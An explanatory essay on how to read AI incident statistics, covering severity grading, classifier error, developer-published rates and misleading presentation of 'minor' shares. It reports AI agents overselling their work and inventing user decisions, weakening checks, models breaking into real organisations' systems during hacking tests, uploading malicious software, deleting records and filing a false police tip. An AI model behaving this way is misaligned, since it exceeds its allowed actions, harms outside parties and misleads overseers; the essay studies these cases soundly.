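The CSET figure describes failures that attracted press attention in the database's early years, and Bajaj's describes failures with well-documented harm. Neither collection started from a list of AI uses, or even of AI failures, so neither figure estimates the share of events that are minor across all AI use.

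### Grades assigned by language models

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each kind of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The scale is based on CSET's but adds numerical criteria. The tracker's interactive chart shows the current distribution of incidents by their highest rating for any kind of harm.

In the data of 10 June 2026 that Giudici and colleagues analysed, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) had a rating of 1 for direct financial harm, and 10 (0.7%) had a rating of 5. Converting their severity scores back into average ratings gives:

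| Direct harm | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Malicious content | 1.65 |
| Civil rights | 1.40 |
| Financial | 1.34 |
| Physical | 1.14 |
| Environmental | 1.00 |

The averages are low partly because few incidents do every kind of harm. A voice-cloning scam may cost somebody their savings and still be rated 1 for physical and environmental harm. If each incident did serious harm of exactly one kind out of ten, 90% of the ratings would be minor even though every incident was serious. Each incident's highest rating is therefore a better basis for calculating the share of incidents that are minor. In the June data, at most 78% of incidents could have been rated 1 for every kind of direct harm, and the real figure is probably well below that.

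In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025), who developed the software, explains how it assigns the ratings. A language model first summarises the reports about an incident and makes a structured list of the harms they describe. It then rates severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings. The software also stores a short justification for each decision so that people can trace mistakes.

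Early spot checks suggested that the tracker's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Some were further off, partly because the original reports were thin or inconsistent. If most incidents belong at the bottom of the scale, even unbiased errors mostly push ratings up. Suppose 900 of 1,000 incidents are truly minor and the other 100 are serious, and software misclassifies 20% of each group. It would grade 180 minor incidents as serious and 20 serious ones as minor, so the minor share would be 74% instead of 90%. The tracker's errors probably distort the share less than this, since a rating can be a point off and still put the incident in the right group.

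MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reported a more careful test. Two experts independently rated ten incidents, then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus. Before that discussion, their severity ratings had a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of only 0.31. Several of the eight language models tested agreed with the consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other.

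That is an easy standard to meet, and the comparison probably favours the models because a consensus should contain fewer individual quirks than one person's ratings, which makes it easier to agree with. A fairer benchmark would be how well a third expert agrees with the consensus. The test also covers only ten incidents, so it can't show much about severe cases. Its most useful finding is that people who read the same news reports often disagree about how bad an incident was. This disagreement alone could produce a difference of a few percentage points between two published shares.

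Across all the classifications in the test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer to the same input 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The initiative plans to reclassify the whole database with a new model and revised instructions, so shares from before and after the change won't be directly comparable. Some of the tracker's figures have already changed. The share of incidents in the EU AI Act's high-risk category fell from 35% in an earlier version to 26% in the current one. Newly added incidents may explain some of the drop. But the models also performed worst on this classification in the June test, where four of the eight agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict.

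### When many moderate events have one cause

A count of incidents also depends on what counts as one incident. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual deepfakes of real people. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6,700 non-consensual images per hour at the peak. A full day at that rate would produce about 160,000 images, 100 times the number of incidents in the MIT tracker. Researchers could count these images as an enormous number of moderate events or group them by cause as a single event that may be severe.

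Gomez and colleagues suggest that one such image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the whole series would score 4 or 5. But when they applied the scale's numerical definitions, the series reached only level 3, though in several categories. The definitions had no good measure of distress or lost dignity, and no rule for combining categories.

McGregor and colleagues proposed that the AI Incident Database treat a repeat with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a "variant" of a known incident rather than a new one. This suits people who want to learn about new kinds of failure, but it makes the number of entries a poor measure of harm. In Atherton's list, one entry covers more than 8,000 Discord users reportedly banned by mistake, while lawyers who relied on invented citations in unrelated court cases have separate entries.

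Mengesha and colleagues show how much the number of entries can differ from the number of harms. They searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. The 12 entries for 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, nearly all from a few composite entries, one of which was based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. Entries rose sixfold and estimated cases at least 5,000-fold, but much of the increase in cases probably reflects what became public in 2025.

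Grouping events by cause also changes the proportion that are minor. If 990 of 1,000 events are minor, the proportion is 99%. If 600 of those minor events have a single cause and together amount to one severe event, counting them as one leaves 390 minor and 11 severe events, and the proportion falls to 97.3%.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks and other financial firms to group computer incidents that have the same root cause. They then check the total against thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients. If one faulty update locks a different 30,000 customers out of their accounts on each of four days, no single day passes that threshold, but the total of 120,000 does.

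AI rules mostly apply to incidents one at a time. According to Gomez and colleagues, California's law refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for combining related ones. The EU AI Act acknowledges that harm can spread at scale but doesn't specify how to detect the pattern. A developer could therefore face thousands of related cases without any of them triggering a report.

Grouping needs limits, however. If "image generators" counts as a cause, every deepfake becomes part of one catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues would group incidents that share a more specific cause and occur within a set period. For continuous harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, they recommend setting a tolerable level and raising the alarm when harm exceeds it, as banks do with fraud losses.

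### What new laws will add to the record

Some future figures will come from reports that developers must file by law. The legal definitions of an incident are far narrower than those of the public databases.

| Law | What counts as reportable |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk |
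| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same events, because the final version adopts California's definition |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone who steals them can run the model. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's law allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's allows two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for everything else.

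Both state laws cover only a handful of frontier developers. The EU duty is broader and includes providers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Even so, most events in the public databases would fall below all three thresholds. Gomez and colleagues describe a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. It would not count as a catastrophe in California, where the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

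A developer might log 10,000 incidents a year, 9,990 of them minor, and report two to the authorities. Minor incidents would make up 99.9% of its own log and probably 0% of the official record, and both figures would be correct.

Outsiders may see few of the official incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them, and that the state laws don't require public disclosure of reports. SB 53 does, though, require California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, to produce an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027.

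Readers of that summary will need to know which kinds of event it includes. Stolen weights count only if somebody dies or is injured, so the summary could omit the theft of a dangerous model because nobody has misused it yet. Deception counts even if it harms nobody, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If every report in a year concerned deception that caused no injury or damage, all of them would rank as harmless on a scale of actual severity, although California law calls each one a critical safety incident.

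## Reading AI developers' figures on model behaviour

AI developers know their exposure, unlike the people who run public incident databases. OpenAI can count how many people use its chatbot ChatGPT in a week, and Anthropic can count its test runs, so both can publish rates. But the same company usually also decides what counts as an event, builds the software that looks for it and grades the result.

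### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The percentages are tiny, but TechBriefly (2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. The third column uses that figure to convert the percentages into numbers of people.

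| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added up to get a total, because some users show more than one of these signs. The two percentage columns aren't fully comparable, because for suicide the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

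OpenAI calls the conversations behind these figures extremely rare. They are a very small share of the total, but the description is misleading about how many people are involved. The share also depends on the denominator. For psychosis and mania, the share of messages is a seventh of the share of users, so a company that wanted a smaller number could quote the share of messages.

A weekly percentage also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total is somewhere between 1.2 million (the same people every week) and about 62 million (different people every week).

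These figures describe the users' condition, and many of these people would have been in distress even without ChatGPT. To judge the product, a reader needs to know how often it answered them badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the rate before or after. If the rate was 10%, it is now 3.5%, and if it was 1%, it is now 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people gets one relevant answer a week, ChatGPT would still give 42,000 bad answers a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

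OpenAI does publish absolute scores from tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91%. But the remaining 9% can't be used as the missing failure rate for normal traffic, because the company chose hard cases and warns that their error rates aren't representative.

The choice of cases can also exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built its new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases its existing models handled imperfectly, according to an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. Suppose two models are equally good and each fails its own random 10% of cases. On a test made only of the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the older model still passed 27% of the mental health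 cases and 50% of the emotional reliance cases. The new model scored 92% and 97%, which probably reflects a real improvement, but a smaller one than the gap suggests.

Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, depending on the topic. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers. If they rated about half of the answers undesired, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. The clinicians therefore often disagreed about which answers were undesired, which limits the precision of any measured change.

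### When most of the flagged cases are false

All the estimates of users in distress depend on classifiers, software that flags conversations showing a given sign. A classifier can miss real cases and flag others by mistake. Its *recall* is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of other cases that it flags. Its *precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, which depends on the recall, the false-positive rate and how common the condition is.

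Take one million users, of whom 700 (0.07%) really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier with a recall of 90%. It flags 630 of the 700. What happens to the other 999,300 people depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Real cases flagged | Others flagged | Share of all users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 9,993 | 1.06% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 630 | 999 | 0.16% | 39% |
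| 0.01% | 630 | 100 | 0.07% | 86% |

Even when a classifier is right about 99.9% of healthy users, most of the people it flags can be healthy, and the share of users it flags can be more than twice the share who have the condition. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It adds that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

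An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them. If $t$ is the true rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the classifier flags a share $q$ of users:

$$q = rt + f(1-t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Suppose that 0.07% were the raw share of users flagged. The true number of people among 800 million could then be very different:

| Recall | False-positive rate | True rate | People per week |
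|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.078% | 620,000 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.022% | 180,000 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.140% | 1,120,000 |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.040% | 320,000 |

A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.07% would flag about that share of people even if nobody were ill. OpenAI published neither the false-positive nor the false-negative rate with its estimates, and didn't explain whether it had corrected for these errors. It did warn that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved. A reader can reasonably conclude that the number is large, probably in the hundreds of thousands, but can't tell whether a later drop from 0.07% to 0.05% is progress without knowing whether the classifier changed.

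Precision is fairly easy to check, because reviewers can read a sample of the flagged conversations. Recall is much harder to check. In the example with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier misses 70 real cases among about 998,000 people it didn't flag, so reviewers would have to examine the conversations of about 14,000 people to find one. Planting known cases among the others, as with the hospital files earlier, takes less work.

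### Anthropic's studies of ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues, reports rates by severity. Claude models graded 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude by their potential to disempower the user, rating each of three kinds of potential harm from none to severe.

| What the conversation could lead to | Severe cases | Approximate number in the sample |
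|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions that conflict with the user's values | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Typical severe cases included Claude confirming a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or writing an entire message to the user's partner that the user seemed to send word for word.

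Each severe rate is below one in 1,000, partly because severe cases are split into three categories. If no conversation fell into more than one category, about one in 700 had severe potential of some kind. Classifier error matters as much here as it does for OpenAI's figures. If the grader wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, about 65% of the 1,150 cases in the first row would be false positives.

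The grades measure potential severity because the researchers could see the conversation but not what the user did next. They are therefore a poor measure of how many people were harmed, but they are useful for finding conversations to study. Users also tended to rate conversations with more potential for harm favourably. A company that relied on complaints would miss many of these conversations, so a low complaint rate is not good evidence of safety.

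Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, looks at agents, which are models that act through software tools. Claude graded 998,481 actions, known as tool calls, that customers' agents had taken through Anthropic's programming interface. It classified 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

A single task can involve many tool calls. If an agent reads 124 files and then sends one email, only 0.8% of its 125 calls are irreversible, but every task of this kind includes an irreversible step. The share of *tasks* with such a step could therefore be far above 0.8%, and it would be a better guide to how often agents need supervision.

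An irreversible action can also be harmless, such as sending a routine delivery notice. The study also found signs of human involvement in 73% of the calls. Even combined with the share of irreversible calls, that figure doesn't show whether people supervised most of the risky ones, because all of the irreversible calls could in principle fall within the other 27%. A breakdown of human involvement by grade would show whether they did.

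### How the population changes the rate

A rate from one group of users may not apply to another. In 2026 the research lab Transluce used language models to check about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for *overselling*, in which an agent leads the user to think its work is more complete or better tested than it is. Some sessions came from a public dataset and others from the work of Transluce's own staff. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences. In one session, a faulty tool returned 16 empty answers to an agent's questions, and the agent invented the user's decisions and recorded them as real.

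Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in the public dataset and 0.1% of sessions in its own traffic. Both rates look reassuringly low, but the first is 18 times the second. The groups differed in their users, tasks and models, so the gap doesn't show that Transluce's staff had better agents or supervised them more closely. But a gap this large means that a single rate is a poor guide to agents in general. If half of the sessions had come from each source, the combined rate would have been about 0.95%, which doesn't describe either group.

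The number of sessions can also overstate the evidence. Transluce separately counted severe cases of agents weakening or skipping checks on their work, and almost half of those in the public data came from one user's sessions. That user had strict written rules for reviewing code, which gave agents more rules to break. Without this user, the rate would have been roughly half as high. An ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow here, because it treats the sessions as independent.

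Even a comparison on the same tests can mislead if it leaves out severity. A cheating rate, for example, doesn't distinguish an agent that takes a harmless shortcut from one that falsifies a result somebody will rely on. Suppose one model cheats in 1% of runs and half of those cases are serious, while another cheats in 8% of runs and 1% of those cases are serious. The first cheats seriously in 0.5% of runs and the second in 0.08%, so the model that cheats less often is about six times as likely to cheat seriously.

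The lack of severity grades matters less when the gap between two models' cheating rates is large. If one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 8%, the first has the higher rate of serious cheating only if serious cases make up more than eight times as large a share of its cheating, which is possible. If the second model cheated in 60% of runs, that share would have to be more than 60 times as large. Without severity grades, a reader can have some confidence in large differences and much less in small ones. Rates from test scenarios also don't predict how often models cheat in everyday work.

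Counts by severity grade also depend on detection. OpenAI has counted no alerts in the top grade for its internal coding agents, but that zero means little unless its monitoring would have caught such a case.

### Anthropic's reports on break-ins

Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had accessed the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The company had told the models that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs.

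In August the company came across a set of transcripts that its search had overlooked, and found a fourth incident there. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. In its September report, Anthropic counts four incidents in seven runs, because one model attacked the same target in four separate runs. A reader can therefore calculate several rates from nearly the same events:

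| Events | Transcripts searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| 7 runs | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

Between July and September, the number of known incidents rose from three to four while the rate per transcript fell by a factor of about 2,500. The models hadn't become safer. Most of the added transcripts probably came from situations in which a break-in was impossible or irrelevant to the task. Transcripts also represent unequal amounts of exposure, since each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

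For prevention, the most important rate is how often a model attacks when it has the opportunity. When Anthropic simulated the situation that Claude Mythos 5 had faced, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Still, the same tendency can produce a rate of one in 120 million when averaged over everything and 80% when measured in a single dangerous situation.

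#### What the search could have missed

The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. If the search caught each serious incident with probability $d$, it would find all four with probability $d^4$, which is 5% when $d$ is about 47%. Finding all four is therefore only evidence that the search catches at least about half of such incidents.

At that lower limit, the chance of missing four further incidents is $0.53^4$, or about 8%, and the chance of missing five is about 4%. Anthropic's result is therefore compatible with as many as four more incidents in the same transcripts. This is a pessimistic reading, and the search may well have been nearly perfect. But Anthropic already knew about the four cases, which probably made them easier to find than incidents of an unfamiliar kind.

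Detection was also slow. The fourth incident took place in January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* praises the report as unusually specific, but notes that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident. Few other developers could afford a search on this scale, and a developer that searches less may have fewer incidents to report.

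#### How the severity changed on a second look

Anthropic also revised its judgement of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It called the incidents serious and acknowledged that it shouldn't have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. A severity grade assigned in July would have needed correcting within six weeks, even though the facts of the attacks were the same in both reports.

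Anthropic gives several reasons for not grading them higher still. Each model kept to its assigned task, worked alone and didn't try to hide its actions. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack and where safeguards missing from the tests would apply. These reasons mostly concern intentions and future risk, but the actual harm was already more than trivial. One model uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and another deleted a company's records.

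One incident shows that actual and potential severity can differ. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic then reran the model from points in the same transcript. It continued the attack in most of the reruns, and the company concluded that the original restraint may have been luck.

AI developers can rerun an incident, at least approximately, to see how often it ends in serious harm, which investigators of a near-collision between aircraft can't do. Developers could therefore publish the range of outcomes across reruns next to the harm that occurred. Reruns would also replace some of the guesswork in grading potential severity. However, they can't reproduce how the outside world would have reacted, and a model may behave differently if the rerun looks like a test.

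Anthropic has asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents independently. METR is allowed to question employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it has a chance to check the number of incidents as well as their grades. A reviewer who saw only the four transcripts could check only the grades.

### The false tip and "minimal" impact

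The October report covers less dramatic conduct, which Anthropic sorts into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting at data behind a fee or access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. The company called the impact of these cases minimal and judged them much less severe than the break-ins.

These categories describe what the models did rather than how much harm resulted, so one category can include very different events. The false homicide tip belongs in the same category as the forms. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Claude agents filed 20 visa applications on a US State Department website. The applications, which presumably belong in that category too, were all incomplete, and the department processed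 none of them. Someone calculating the share of minor cases would first have to decide whether to count them as 20 events or one.

The police tip is the best-documented case. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Search Engine Journal notes that the page described no suspect. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone.

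According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Detection took 72 days and notification another nine. The police called the delay unacceptable. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that they hadn't noticed the tip and found it in their records only after the company called.

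"Minimal" fairly describes the actual harm, since a spam filter stopped the tip. But the filter belonged to the police, so Anthropic can't count it in its model's favour. A reader can grade potential severity by changing one plausible detail, in this case by supposing the filter had let the tip through. Detectives might have spent hours looking for a witness who didn't exist, or given weight to a sighting that never happened. They might also have set the tip aside quickly, because the form contained no name or contact details. A middle grade seems right, well above "minimal" and well below the break-ins.

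The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes a White House statement that described the October cases more harshly than Anthropic did, as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the White House's concerns whether the models had permission and Anthropic's concerns the consequences. The administration also said it would now require AI companies to notify affected parties.

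Anthropic cited the low impact but also warned against dismissing the findings because of it. Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports the company's reason, which is that the same behaviour could do much more damage as models become more capable. A reader who saw only the word "minimal" in a headline would have missed this warning.

Future counts will be hard to compare with this one. Anthropic plans to disclose more cases as it searches more transcripts, so the number could rise even if its models behave better. It has also cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations for now, which removes much of the opportunity for such conduct. A fall in new cases from those tests would therefore show that the restriction works, but not whether the models would behave differently if access were restored.

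Comparing companies is also hard. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert interviewed by Reuters suspects leading developers have had other incidents they haven't detected or disclosed. If so, the company with the most recorded incidents may simply be the one that searched hardest and published what it found.

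## How reassuring statistics are built, and what to report instead

A developer's record can look worse because it searched thoroughly for events, or better because of how the results are presented. A publisher can raise the share of events it reports as minor without preventing any harm or printing an incorrect number.

### Six choices that raise the share

A hypothetical warehouse company records 1,000 events in a year. It grades 900 as minor, 60 as moderate and 40 as severe, so its minor share is 90%. Each row of the table shows one change to how the company presents its record.

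| Choice | What the company does | New minor share |
|---|---|---|
| Count more trivial events | Logs 3,000 paper cuts and blocked aisles it used to ignore | 3,900 of 4,000, or 97.5% |
| Merge grades | Reports minor and moderate events together as "low severity" | 960 of 1,000, or 96% |
| Grade only by outcome | Regrades as minor 30 severe and 40 moderate events that hurt nobody, such as a falling pallet that missed a worker | 970 of 1,000, or 97% |
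| Pool safe and dangerous operations | Adds 1,000 events from its offices, 998 minor and two moderate | 1,898 of 2,000, or 94.9% |
| Pick the period | Reports only its best quarter | 230 of 250, or 92% |
| Leave out the count | Reports only the percentage for the next year, when events triple | 2,790 of 3,000, or 93% |

In the last row, events above minor severity rose from 100 to 210, but a reader who sees only "93%, up from 90%" will think safety has improved. If the company combined the first four choices, only the ten events that seriously injured somebody would still count as severe, and it could announce that 99.8% of 5,000 events were of low severity.

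Most of these choices can have honest reasons. Companies log trivial events to learn from near misses. Grading by outcome makes graders more consistent because it leaves them less to imagine. Merging two grades can protect privacy if one of them contains only one injured person.

Pooling sites makes sense if individual sites have too few events to calculate a meaningful share of minor events, but the pooled share can rise even when the share falls at every site. Suppose it falls from 90% to 88% in the warehouses and from 99.8% to 99% in the offices. If warehouse events drop from 1,000 to 500 while office events double to 2,000, the pooled share rises from 94.9% to 96.8%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

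A publisher can honestly start a new series when the rules change, as the NRC's did in May 2026, but picking the best quarter after seeing the results is misleading. If the company averages 25 events above minor per quarter and nothing changes, the best of four quarters will typically have about 20, so luck alone would produce the 92% in the table.

Leaving out the count is the hardest choice to defend, because whoever calculated the percentage already had the count. Privacy or security concerns occasionally justify leaving it out.

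It helps to ask whether the publisher would have made the same choice if that choice had lowered the share, though outsiders usually can't tell. The publisher can remove the doubt by printing the figure under both the old and new rules for a year.

### Why a high percentage persuades

Readers can judge a percentage against 100%, so they can see that 99.7% is high, but 36 serious incidents could be many or few. *Pseudoinefficacy*, a study of how people feel about helping children in need, similarly notes that the proportion helped usually affects people's feelings more than the number helped, which is hard to judge on its own.

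In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) tested this by asking 54 students to imagine that they were officials in a small country. Two of the programmes they considered would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each against a transport or jobs programme, not against the other, on a scale from −6 to +6. The small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. When asked outright, 44% thought it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, although nearly all the students had just confirmed that both programmes would save the same number.

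In a second experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The researchers excluded the 17% who believed it would save substantially more people in a small camp. The rest chose to send the plane 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% of the time when the camp was large.

The third experiment asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Their median minimum was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Someone who applied those medians would fund a treatment that saved 10,000 people from the first disease but reject one that saved 50,000 from the second.

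The preference for high shares weakened when the same students saw all the options together, with the number of lives each would save. More than 60% then ranked the treatments by lives saved, and only about 16% by the share saved. (The paper's percentages for this task add up to about 110%, so at least one is wrong.)

In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) found that comparing options side by side doesn't always help. His 44 students chose, for example, between saving 225 of 300 people from anthrax and saving 230 of 920. Across several such scenarios, 48% of their answers favoured the higher share over the higher number. In a second study, 49 of 70 students said afterwards that the number should matter more than the share. Those who had favoured the share most strongly tended to acknowledge that the share had influenced them too much, or the number too little.

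These results have limits. The participants were students making imaginary choices, and Bartels's options differed by only five lives, so favouring the higher share meant saving only five fewer people. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to repeat the two camp experiments in *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021). FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed because three attempts at the first experiment found the opposite effect. People therefore probably do favour a high share, but how strongly they favour it depends heavily on how they see the numbers.

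None of these experiments used incident statistics, so they apply here only by analogy. Still, a reader who learns only that "99.7% were minor" is judging a share in isolation, which is when numbers seem to affect judgment least.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study in which the perceived size of a war's death toll grew roughly as the number of deaths to the power of 0.32, so ten times as many deaths felt only about twice as large. When the researchers gave the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99, so perceived size grew almost in proportion to the number of deaths. Publishers may therefore inform people better by reporting "one severe incident a month" than "0.05% of incidents were severe".

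### Transocean's best year

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, nine of them employees of the rig's owner, Transocean. A few weeks later Transocean's chief executive told Congress that in 2009 the company had its lowest-ever rate of recordable injuries and won a federal safety award. He did not mention that four employees had died that year, or that the board's pay committee had cancelled the top executives' bonuses because of the deaths.

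The next spring, in its annual proxy statement to shareholders, the company claimed an "exemplary statistical safety record" for 2010 despite the loss of life. By its two chosen measures, it had "recorded the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the United States, asked what that claim was based on. Transocean (2011) replied in May with the figures below and explained how it had calculated them.

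| Measure | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Potential-severity rate | 32.79 | 34.01 | 41.49 | 35.35 |
| Deaths | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The injury rate is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable cases, including deaths, per 200,000 hours worked. A death counts as much as a cut that needs stitches. Hallowell and colleagues found that the TRIR is mostly noise. Transocean's employees worked about 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 149 cases, nine of them deaths. Over the same number of hours, the improvement from 0.77 amounts to about six fewer cases. Luck could easily explain that improvement, since the 95% interval for 2010 runs from 0.62 to 0.87 and so includes 0.77.

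Transocean designed its own measure, the potential-severity rate, which scores each incident by the harm it could have caused. An incident gets 1 point for potential first aid, 3 for medical treatment, 5 for restricted work, 7 or 15 for time off work, depending on its length, and 30 for a death. The company adds up the points, multiplies by 200,000 and divides by hours worked.

Transocean had calculated this rate only since 2007, so the company's "history" was four years long. The published rates for 2007 and 2008 were lower than the one for 2010, but in 2009 Transocean stopped lowering the points for mitigating factors, which raised the rate. It estimated that 2008 would have scored 43.5 under the new method but gave no figure for 2007. If the change had the same proportional effect on 2007, that year's rate would have been about 42, and 2010 would be the best of the four years.

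#### Why the weights didn't help

Transocean's statistics included nine of the 11 deaths, and the company still recorded its best year for safety. The potential-severity rate left out the other two victims because they worked for other companies. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, was wrong to write that the statistics ignored the 11 deaths.

The Deepwater Horizon received 383 points for 113,032 hours of work, a rate of 677.7, which is about 20 times the rate for the rest of the fleet. But the fleet had about 130 other rigs, so the disaster contributed only 5% of its 7,133 points. Without the Deepwater Horizon, the company's rate would have been 33.5 instead of 35.35.

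The weights were also too close together. The nine deaths added 30 points each, or 270 in total. The company could offset that with 270 fewer incidents with the potential for a first-aid injury, or about two fewer per rig. British railways count a death as 1,000 ordinary injuries. On that scale, the nine deaths would have added 9,000 points, more than Transocean's whole fleet scored in 2010.

Raising the weight for a death would not have fixed the measure, because it scored potential harm. A dropped tool that could have killed someone got the same 30 points as a death, so a heavier weight would have raised both scores. Potential severity is useful for finding dangers before anyone is hurt, but an assessment of a year in which people died also needs a separate count of actual deaths.

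The scale also had no grade above a single death, even for an event that could kill everybody on a rig, and oil spilled into the sea scored no points.

Deaths more than doubled between 2009 and 2010 while the overall injury rate fell, so neither year was better on both measures. Whether 2010 was better overall depended entirely on the weight Transocean had chosen to give each.

#### How the measures affected pay

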